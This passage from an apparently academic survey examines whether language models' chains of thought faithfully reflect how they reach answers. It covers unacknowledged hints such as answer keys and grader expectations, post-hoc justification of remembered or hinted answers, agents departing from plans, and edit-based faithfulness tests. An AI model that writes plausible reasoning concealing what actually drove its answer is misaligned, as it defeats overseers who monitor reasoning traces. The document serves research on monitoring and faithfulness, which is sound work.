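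*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mixed picture. In a small Qwen model, a probe of the activations at the first reasoning step predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. The classifier only weighed individual words, so a good judge might have found more in the text. Yuan and colleagues failed to use the signal to fix answers. Accuracy fell from 65% to 35% when they copied activations from correct runs into new ones, so a model can apparently carry information about an error without being able to correct it.

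### How often models correct their own errors silently

Inserted errors may exaggerate the problem. The models could solve most of these questions unaided, so they could easily reach the right answer despite the error. Models tend to make their own errors on questions they find hard. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model's first step is wrong, its final answer is usually wrong too.

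Phan and colleagues found that wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of unedited traces. The highest rate came from an 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K. Its reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of questions, so it silently corrected about 11% of its errors. The same model went from right reasoning to a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. If it slipped as often after wrong reasoning, and each slip randomly changed one digit of a three-digit number, only about one in 3,000 traces with wrong reasoning would end with the right answer. Random slips therefore can't explain the 11%, though errors in reading off the reasoning's conclusion might explain some of it.

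*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also looked for silent corrections in unedited reasoning, and found none except where the model had probably seen the question in training. This makes silent correction look rarer, but the exceptions still aren't faithful, because a model that remembers an answer did not get it from the faulty steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also treats memorised knowledge as one of the unwritten sources of right answers.

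### When coding agents depart from a plan

An agent's actions are logged, so a checker can compare its plan with what it did. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by a coding agent, SWE-agent, to fix real software bugs. The standard prompt gave the agent a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

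They scored each run in three ways. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that appear. Order compliance is the share whose first appearances are in the right order. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases outside the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (phase compliance × order compliance × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the four phases. It scores 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so PC is about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers both the phase and order scores, because a missing phase can't be in the right order.

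Following the plan was associated with success for two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but had no clear relationship with success for the other two. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs tended to look slightly more compliant than its successful ones.

Departing from the plan may sometimes help. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, every model fixed some bugs it had failed to fix when given the plan. In the cases they inspected, the agent following the plan wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Skipping the test could have been good judgement, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the models may have remembered some of the fixes.

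Overall, though, every model fixed fewer bugs without the plan. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell a lot, even though it had followed the plan least. A plan can therefore influence an agent that doesn't carry out every item in it, so low coverage does not show that the plan was irrelevant.

The agents in that study received their plan from the prompt. Oota and colleagues tested agents on plans the models had written themselves, for simulated household tasks, website tasks and software bugs. On the bugs, only 12% to 25% of runs passed their all-or-nothing test, which allows no revisions. An agent that plans to look for a mug in the cupboard and then on the shelf has good reason to skip the shelf if it finds the mug in the cupboard, but the test would still count the plan as broken.

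People also find it hard to agree on what counts as a departure. Two annotators who judged 100 of the household runs agreed with a kappa of only 0.35, and the automatic check agreed with them about as well. In Liu and colleagues' study, agreement on which phase an action belonged to was 0.99. Recognising a broad phase such as patching is much easier than deciding whether an action carries out a sentence in a plan.

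Forcing agents to follow a fixed plan had mixed results. On software bugs, it raised Gemma 4's success rate from 13% to 25%, but raised DeepSeek-V4's rate only from 36% to 37%. On one set of website tasks, it cut DeepSeek-V4's rate from 47% to 37%. Oota and colleagues report a much larger gain on household tasks, from 48% to 92%, but the agent that achieved it tried several plans and chose the best result. They did not compare runs that followed the plan with runs that departed from it.

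Developers' standing instructions give similar results. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions in project files against agents' code changes and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents followed most instructions either always or never, which suggests many departures are systematic. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, since an instruction that applies to only one change can score only 0% or 100%.

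### When an agent's action doesn't match its last thought

A mismatch between a thought and the very next action is harder to explain as honest revision, because little has happened in between. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, labelled pairs of thoughts and next actions by hand in 120 runs of three bug-fixing agents. Only 1.4% to 3.7% of actions failed to match the thought before them.

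Mismatches were more common in failed runs. With RepairAgent, 12 of 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with one of 10 successful runs. Failed runs were also longer, averaging 40 rounds against 22. If each round had a 1.4% chance of a mismatch, 27% of 22-round runs and 43% of 40-round runs would contain at least one, so length alone could explain much of the difference.

A simple slip can cause a harmful mismatch. In one case, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix for a bug and intended to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The confusion lasted until round 38, although the correct patch had been available at round 6. Nothing in the mismatch suggests a hidden motive or a second line of reasoning.

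Changes of direction between thoughts were far more common, occurring in 37 of RepairAgent's 40 runs and 34 of OpenHands's. Some led the agent away from a promising fix, but others helped. In one run, OpenHands spent six rounds reading the same part of a program and then turned to reproducing the bug.

### Which breaks prove most

A broken link is the best evidence of unfaithfulness when the model was unlikely to get its answer from the steps by accident, such as when the right answer comes after wrong steps or a wrong answer matches a hint in the prompt. The evidence is stronger if the same answer keeps returning when the checker resamples it. But if the model had answered £268, a slip would be a reasonable explanation.

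Missing plan items are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a plan describes what the model intends to do and can be sincere even if the model later finds a better method. An unexplained departure from the plan is more suspicious than an announced one, but the model may just have lost track of a long plan. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success.

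Even a silent correction that persists across resampling shows only that the written steps don't fully explain the answer. It doesn't show that the model ignored them or meant to mislead anyone.

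## Can reasoning pass every check and still be post hoc?

The sound solution to the bottle problem (12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 10 = 86, 86 × 3 = 258) passes a traceability check. A model could have worked out £258 this way, or it could have remembered £258 from its training data and then written three calculations that lead to it. The text would be the same either way, so a check of the text alone would pass both.

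The general argument has two premises:

1. A traceability check reads only text: the question, the plan, the steps and the answer.
2. A model that already has its answer can write text in which every link holds.

If both are true, passing the check does not establish that the reasoning is faithful.

The claim that the check reads only text is true of any chain of thought, though an agent's log also records what the agent did. The claim about models that already have an answer needs only one example, such as the model that researchers trained on ordinary chains of thought to reason post hoc. The argument is therefore sound, but it shows only that a pass can't prove the reasoning wasn't post hoc. A pass could still be good evidence of that if models that already have an answer rarely produce fully linked traces.

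### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a chain of thought where the model settles on its final answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe on the model's activations. In *forced answering*, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose. They also had a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report whether the model had committed to an answer.

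On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

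That trace would pass a traceability check, because considering each option and then choosing one is coherent. Yet much of the text on these questions was unnecessary, since stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the accuracy.

Early confidence in an answer doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning has no effect, because the model may still be checking that answer. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in an answer that suited Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe changed to a different answer.

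### When a linked trace is hard to fake

A common reply to the argument is that some tasks need the written steps. If a model can't reach the answer without writing them, it has no answer to justify when it starts.

The GPQA results support this reply, because all three of Boppana and colleagues' methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, which suggests that on the harder questions the text kept pace with the model's internal state. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so it may have settled some of its answers to hard questions early too.

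How hard a question is depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could generally decode the answer earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones. A later model may simply recall the answer to a question that its predecessor had to work through in writing.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* reports a similar difference in a small Qwen model deciding whether requests for music playlists were safe. Errors inserted into the reasoning had a lasting effect on the model's activations in hard cases but only a brief one in easy cases. However, the researchers defined hard cases as those where inserted errors made the model perform worse, so some of the difference follows from that definition.

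The reply also fails if the model can get the answer from somewhere else, such as the prompt, because the question is then no longer hard. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with a cosine of 0.8 and a result of 4. An analysis of its internal workings found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

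Whether a traceability check would catch this depends on how thorough it is. A judge that checks only whether 4 follows from 0.8 will pass the step. A program that recalculates the cosine will find a fault unless the true value is 0.8. In mathematics, a wrong answer has no sound derivation, so a model that adopts a wrong hint must make a mistake somewhere in a complete solution, and a thorough check can find it. No such mistake is guaranteed when the hint is right or when the steps are matters of judgement.

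### Hints the reasoning leaves out

Researchers use hints so that they partly know why an answer changed. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that cues such as suggested answers influenced models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

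Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with twelve open models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Each model answered every question with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to that option, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought openly depended on the hint.

| Hint in the prompt | Cases where the answer switched | Share acknowledged |
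|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag labelled as the answer key contains this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted them only weakly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025), a study of over 9,000 test cases, also reports systematic underreporting of hints.

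If a trace acknowledges the hint, a traceability check can link the answer to it and correctly pass the trace. If the trace leaves the hint out, the check has only the question, an argument for option B and the answer B to compare. The omission breaks no link, because no step cites the hint as support. The check might still find a false statement or a gap in the argument, since B is wrong, but the disclosure rates don't show how often that would happen.

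A checker could list every item in the prompt that no step uses. The list would include an unacknowledged hint, but also every harmless detail. Young's remaining kind of hint, which rarely changed an answer, would not be listed because it only moved the wrong option to position A and added no sentence to the prompt.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also used a method that first searched for phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judges. With this method, the disclosure rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%. Many traces apparently mention the professor but present something else as the reason. A traceability check should also distinguish between mentioning something and presenting it as the reason. Sonnet's rate for R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young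 suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

The checker also needs to read the reasoning, because an audit of only the final response would miss most signs of the hint. A keyword search found such signs in about 87.5% of the reasoning sections but in only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Newer models do not necessarily reason more faithfully. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggested that its reasoning was less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios.

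A hint can also make the reasoning redundant. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 stories in which most readers thought the narrator was in the wrong, with and without a cue that the narrator was not in the wrong. The model's answers favored the narrator 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. At least one step lastingly changed the probability of the final answer by ten percentage points or more in 58% of traces without the cue, but in only 15% with it. The steps in the other 85% of traces with the cue could still be relevant, coherent and properly linked to the answer.

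Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A checker that reads one trace at a time could pass both traces, because the contradiction appears only when someone compares them.

### Right answers with sound derivations

Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so a careful checker had an error to find. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie removed that advantage by putting the right answer in the prompt, presented as a user's guess. They tested six models with seven or eight billion parameters on arithmetic, science and yes-or-no factual questions. For each model, they read by hand the reasoning from 30 cases where the guess changed the model's answer from wrong to right.

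Of the 180 traces, 173 did not acknowledge the guess (90% to 100%, depending on the model). Of those 173, 87 contained a valid derivation of the answer (37% to 59%, depending on the model). Even a perfect check of the links would therefore have passed about half the traces that omitted the guess, which had apparently changed the answer.

In one arithmetic example, the model's answer changes from wrong to right after it sees a guess, while the visible reasoning looks the same. If the steps really are the same, at most one of the two answers can follow from them. A traceability check would flag the unaided answer and pass the one given after the guess.

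The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Richards and colleagues' claim that chains of thought can't serve as dependable evidence of reasoning. Any change to a prompt can change an answer, so the content of the guess may not have caused some of the switches. One person labelled all the traces. The model may also have really used a valid derivation, if the guess led it to look for a better method. Richards and colleagues warn that their rates can't be applied to ordinary questions, which contain no planted guess.

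### Can reasoning be faithful if it omits the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. Leaving something out therefore makes it incomplete, but does not necessarily mean that it misrepresents what happened.

To test whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry its influence, they separated two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. For the direct route, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written without it:

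Direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

For the route through the text, they left the hint out and inserted the reasoning the model had written under its influence:

Indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Text that never mentioned the professor still pushed the models towards the professor's answer. When the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits post-hoc reasoning better.

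This is good evidence that such text can help produce the answer, but it is less reassuring to an auditor. The hint might lead a model to write a one-sided case for B, which then leads it to choose B. Every link from the steps to the answer would be genuine, but the auditor would not learn why the model argued for B.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that adopted the hint would mention it. For the professor hint and Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. They take this as a sign that the model was abbreviating. But 16 responses would include a mention about 90% of the time even if each one independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and an auditor usually has only one response to read.

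They found that more sampling hardly helped with the other two hints on the small models, and argue that random disclosure would have increased at a similar rate for every hint. But if models disclose a hint very rarely, its disclosure rate would also stay nearly flat over 16 samples.

### Do faithfulness tests measure more than consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise a similar doubt about tests that do more than read a trace. One such test inserts a word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. They argue that tests like this measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another, without examining the process that produced them. A model could answer with one set of parameters, explain with another,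 and still produce outputs that agree. They therefore regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

The objection applies with more force to a traceability check, which doesn't even change the question.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same eleven models and found that the results varied widely. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others, because it hardly reacted to changes in its input. If all these tests measured faithfulness, their results should agree much more closely, though one of the tests may still come close to measuring it.

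Their claim that consistency is necessary is also open to question. They acknowledge that a model could use shared parameters and still give contradictory answers. A copying error can also make faithful reasoning inconsistent with its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence for or against faithfulness.

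Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It gets closer to the model's workings, but they still call it a measure of self-consistency. By that standard, hardly any practical test would qualify as a test of faithfulness. One reply is that people often establish causes in systems they can't see inside by changing one thing and watching the effect, and experiments that edit the trace use the same method.

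Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer another reply: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed one or two details. Other language models predicted the new answer, first without the original explanation and then with it. If A is the accuracy of these predictions, the measure is

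NSG = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, NSG would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. The conclusions also held for chains of thought. So a model's own explanation seems to contain information about its decision process that a plausible explanation from another model lacks.

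Changing the details of a dilemma and comparing a model's answers can show what a traceability check misses, although this is still evidence from outputs. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A traceability check would have passed the original explanation, because the principle supports going straight. About 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations were bad enough that all five models predicting its answer to the changed question got it wrong.

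### Correct citations that the model did not use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes how citations can also be post hoc in systems that search for documents, answer a question from them and cite them. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the documents says that it is Berlin. A model could answer from memory and then cite that document because it agrees. The citation would be correct, even though the model didn't use the document to reach its answer. Similarly, a software team can add an accurate trace link after the work is finished.

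Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A traceability check can test the first two conditions, but testing the third requires an experiment.

Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere designed for answering from documents. They took short phrases from its cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without any supporting facts to other documents, and asked the questions again. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

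Wallat and colleagues take this as evidence that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the citations they counted were superficial links. A stray phrase doesn't support a statement, so a checker who read the added phrase in context could reject them. The results suggest that the model often chose citations by matching words. If so, some of its correct citations probably came about the same way, but the experiment doesn't count those. The procedure may also have encouraged word matching, because the model wrote its answer without citations first and then again with them.

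### How much should a pass change an auditor's mind?

Since a pass can't settle the matter, an auditor needs to know how far it should shift the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of traces are unfaithful, and that a check flags 40% of the unfaithful traces and 10% of the faithful ones. For 1,000 traces, that gives:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 120 | 180 | 300 |
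| Faithful | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Of the 810 traces that pass, 180 are unfaithful, or about 22%. Of the 190 that the check flags, 120 are unfaithful, or about 63%. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a pass:

P(unfaithful | pass) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22

A flag more than doubles the auditor's estimate of the probability that a trace is post hoc, while a pass lowers it only from 30% to 22%. A pass is weak evidence because most traces pass whether or not they are post hoc.

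These figures also depend on how many traces are unfaithful to begin with. If only 5% were, the same check would put the chance that a trace is unfaithful at about 3% after a pass and about 17% after a flag, so most flagged traces would be faithful.

Real checks may do worse than the invented one. In Richards and colleagues' experiment, about half the traces that omitted the guess had invalid reasoning, so a perfect link check would have flagged roughly 50% of them. But in Mittal and Arike's tests, even the judge with the fewest false alarms on whole solutions, o4-mini, flagged 40% of the sound ones. If 30% of traces were unfaithful, those two rates would put the chance that a trace is unfaithful at about 26% after a pass and about 35% after a flag. The rates come from different tasks and should not be combined for a real estimate, but they show how much false alarms can reduce a check's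 value.

A single detection rate also hides differences between kinds of unfaithfulness. The check may catch most traces with a skipped step but be unable to detect those that justify a remembered answer with a sound calculation. If the text of these traces is indistinguishable from that of faithful ones, the check will flag 10% of each, and the auditor's estimate should stay at 30% whatever the result.

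## What does editing the plan or a step reveal that reading it does not?

When an engineer changes a requirement, a tool can mark its link to the code as suspect until someone checks whether the code must change too. An auditor can similarly test a link in a reasoning trace by changing one end and checking whether the other end changes to match. Researchers call such an edit an *intervention*.

Suppose two models write the same sound solution to the bottle problem, but one worked out £258 from its steps and the other remembered it. To tell them apart, an auditor changes the second step in both from 86 bottles to 80, deletes everything after it, and has each model continue. The model that relies on its steps should write 80 × 3 = 240 and answer £240, while the other may well still answer £258.

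The trace links predict what each edit should do:

| Edit | Answer if the model uses the edited text |
|---|---|
| Change S1 from 96 to 98 | £264 |
| Change S2 from 86 to 80 | £240 |
| Delete P2 from the plan, along with all the steps | £288, unless the model points out the gap |
| Reword S2 as "that leaves 86 bottles" | £258, because the meaning is the same |

The auditor has to delete the later steps because the model could otherwise copy 258 from S3. Edits to the plan are harder to interpret, because if the model still subtracts the broken bottles after the auditor deletes P2, it may have read about them in the question.

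If a model depends on a step, changing that step should predictably change the answer. Nwadike and colleagues base a simple test on this idea, and they consider the trace weak evidence about the computation if such edits rarely change the answer. Most published experiments edit steps or conclusions. A few edit plans, for instance by removing the plan from a coding agent's prompt or corrupting the plans of models specially trained to follow them.

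### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

Two of the basic edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the model already gives its final answer when the chain is cut off halfway, it probably didn't need the second half.

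In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question was about a country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose 4.67%, since 6% was not one of the options.

The results varied widely by subject. The model's answer with the chain of thought differed from its answer without it more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning ranked the subjects in nearly the same order. Larger models generally depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones.

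Reasoning can influence an answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, writing a chain of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers were more sensitive to edits to that chain than in any subject except algebra. An auditor therefore can't use the gain in accuracy to estimate how much a model relies on its steps.

Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer as a sign that the model relied on its reasoning. But a garbled sentence might change an answer just by confusing the model, and the model in the television example switched to an option that nothing in its reasoning supported. Later tests avoid this problem with edits that imply one specific new answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies the same approach to edits of a model's internal states, counting an edit as effective only if the answer changes to the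 predicted one.

### Editing work that implies a single answer

Somov and colleagues used tasks in which a function C gives a single answer y for any version of the intermediate work m, so they could predict the result of every edit. The models marked chemistry answers with a checklist, checked claims by answering yes-or-no sub-questions, checked statements about a table by writing a query, and traced short programs line by line.

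After scoring how often a model's answer matched its own work, they replaced m with an edited version m\*, asked for the answer again, and calculated a stricter score that requires a match both times:

F_strong = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ\*) = yᵢ\*]

In one chemistry case, Qwen3 8B marked seven checklist items as true and gave a score of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model gave a score of 6, so it passed. Their programming example is a function that adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace shows 4 and the answer is 8. If someone changes the 4 to a 7, the answer should become 14, but a model that ignores the trace and reruns the function will still answer 8.

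These are the scores for the two largest of the twelve models:

| Task | Model | Matches its own work | Matches the edited work | Matches both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry marking | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Chemistry marking | Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Fact-checking | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Fact-checking | Qwen3 235B | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Tables | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
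| Tables | Qwen3 235B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Code traces | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Code traces | Qwen3 235B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Averaged across all twelve models, the strict score was 18 to 24 percentage points below the first score on three of the tasks and 7 points below it on tables.

Some of that drop would occur even if editing made no difference. If a model adds up correctly 83% of the time and its errors are independent, it would succeed twice in a row only 69% of the time. Qwen3 235B's strict score on chemistry is 70%, and it matched edited checklists exactly as often as its own. On that task, the edits are no evidence that it ignored the checklist.

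Its results on code differ. Among the twelve models, Qwen3 235B was the most consistent with its own code traces and the least likely to follow an edited one. A traceability check that recomputed each answer from the trace would have ranked it first. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.26 before and after the edits. Within this family, the larger model's traces look much better when read but influence its answers less.

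### Failing to calculate or ignoring the trace

A model might fail to follow an edit because it finds C hard to compute. Somov and colleagues tested this by giving eight of the models a tool that computes C exactly. Each model had to send its intermediate work to the tool, and the tool's result counted as the answer. After an edit, the model passed if it sent the tool the edited version.

For most combinations of model and task, the gap between the two scores was below 0.03. The main exceptions were small models on chemistry, which had trouble writing a correct tool call. Gemma 2 2B, for example, had a gap of 0.26.

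The paper's conclusion attributes the gap largely to the models being bad at working out the answer that the edited structure implied. But when discussing the code task, the paper argues that capable models bypassed the trace and calculated the answer from the program itself.

Bypassing the trace explains the code results better than difficulty does. Qwen3 235B's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time, so it could usually get from a trace to an answer when both agreed with the program. Getting an answer from an edited trace takes much the same calculation, but the model's answers matched edited traces only 17% of the time. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the chemistry results, where most of the task is adding up the checklist and editing made little difference to the larger models.

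Sending the edited text to a tool is mostly copying, so the tool's success doesn't show whether the model uses that text when it answers on its own. The tool does give users a practical way to make the answer follow from the visible work, regardless of what the model would have done alone.

### Training that improves only what a reader can see

Somov and colleagues also tried using *preference training* to make two models follow edits. This method shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to give the better one. Here, the better answer followed the edited work, and the worse one matched what the original question implied.

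For Qwen3 8B, the training had these effects:

| Task | Matches its own work | Matches both |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry marking | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| Fact-checking | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| Tables | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Code traces | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |

Training helped on chemistry by both measures. On fact-checking, the model's verdicts matched its checklists much more often after training, but the model was no better at changing its verdict when the checklist was edited.

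The model's accuracy on fact-checking also rose, from 63% to 92%, which may explain why the scores diverged. A correct checklist always agrees with a correct verdict, so as models get more questions right, their work and answers will match more often whether or not one depends on the other.

### Changing the conclusion of a draft

The models in that study wrote a short structure and then answered, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. Reasoning models first write a long draft, then a reply that may contain further explanation before the final answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, edited both the steps and the conclusions of such drafts in six open models.

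Researchers tested the reasoning steps by inserting a false restatement of the question. Some insertions shifted the option labels by one, so that A became B. Others added a mistake to the option the model had chosen. A model passed if it openly corrected the insertion and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the insertion and changed its conclusion to match. Average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and from 49% to 68% on factual questions from MMLU.

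To test the conclusions, they changed the end of the draft so that it favoured a different option. In one version, they added only a bare statement that another answer was correct. In the other, GPT-4o mini wrote a plausible argument for it. They then measured two things:

- *Draft reliance* is the share of cases where the model gives the same answer whether it replies immediately or writes an explanation first. A low rate means that new reasoning in the reply is changing the answer.
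- *Draft-answer consistency* is the share of cases where the final answer matches the edited conclusion.

In a question about Tunisia, the edited draft ended with option B. The model chose B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain itself first, it cited a survey and chose A. That case fails on reliance, and the longer reply also fails on consistency.

Three of the models have the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B, but different later training:

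| Model | GPQA, reliance | GPQA, consistency | MMLU, reliance | MMLU, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 67.1% | 40.8% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 66.8% | 29.9% | 78.1% | 49.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 83.8% | 19.5% | 85.6% | 13.4% |

QwQ usually gave the same answer with or without an explanation, but that answer seldom matched the edited conclusion. Extra reasoning in the reply therefore can't account for most of these mismatches.

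QwQ may still have used its draft, which contained pages of reasoning for the original answer followed by a short passage contradicting it. A careful reader might also trust the longer reasoning over the ending. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that disregarding a wrong conclusion can make a model more accurate, but they care about consistency because a monitor reads the draft to predict what the model will do.

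Skywork-OR1 is the DeepSeek model in the first row with reinforcement learning added, so the two can be compared more directly. Its consistency is lower than the DeepSeek model's by 11 percentage points on GPQA and 32 points on MMLU. The reward used in the added training may have led it to answer from its own solution rather than from the draft's conclusion.

### Results from newer models

All six of those models are now old. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a larger experiment on twelve open reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Qwen3 series. They had another model, o3, write flawed arguments for wrong answers to 7,186 problems in seven subjects. They placed each argument at the start of a tested model's reasoning, as if that model had written it, and let the model continue.

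Their measure depends on the *stance* of each part of a response, meaning the answer that the part supports. A response has *stance consistency* if every part supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly identifies a flaw in that part and changes course. The inserted argument has *causal influence* if it changes the stance of either the later reasoning or the final answer, compared with the model's ordinary response. If o is the ordinary response and o′ the response after the insertion, then

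RF(o, o′) = 1 if o and o′ are both consistent and the insertion had causal influence, and 0 otherwise

Han and colleagues score only cases where the inserted argument and the model's own reasoning support different answers. By this measure, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful.

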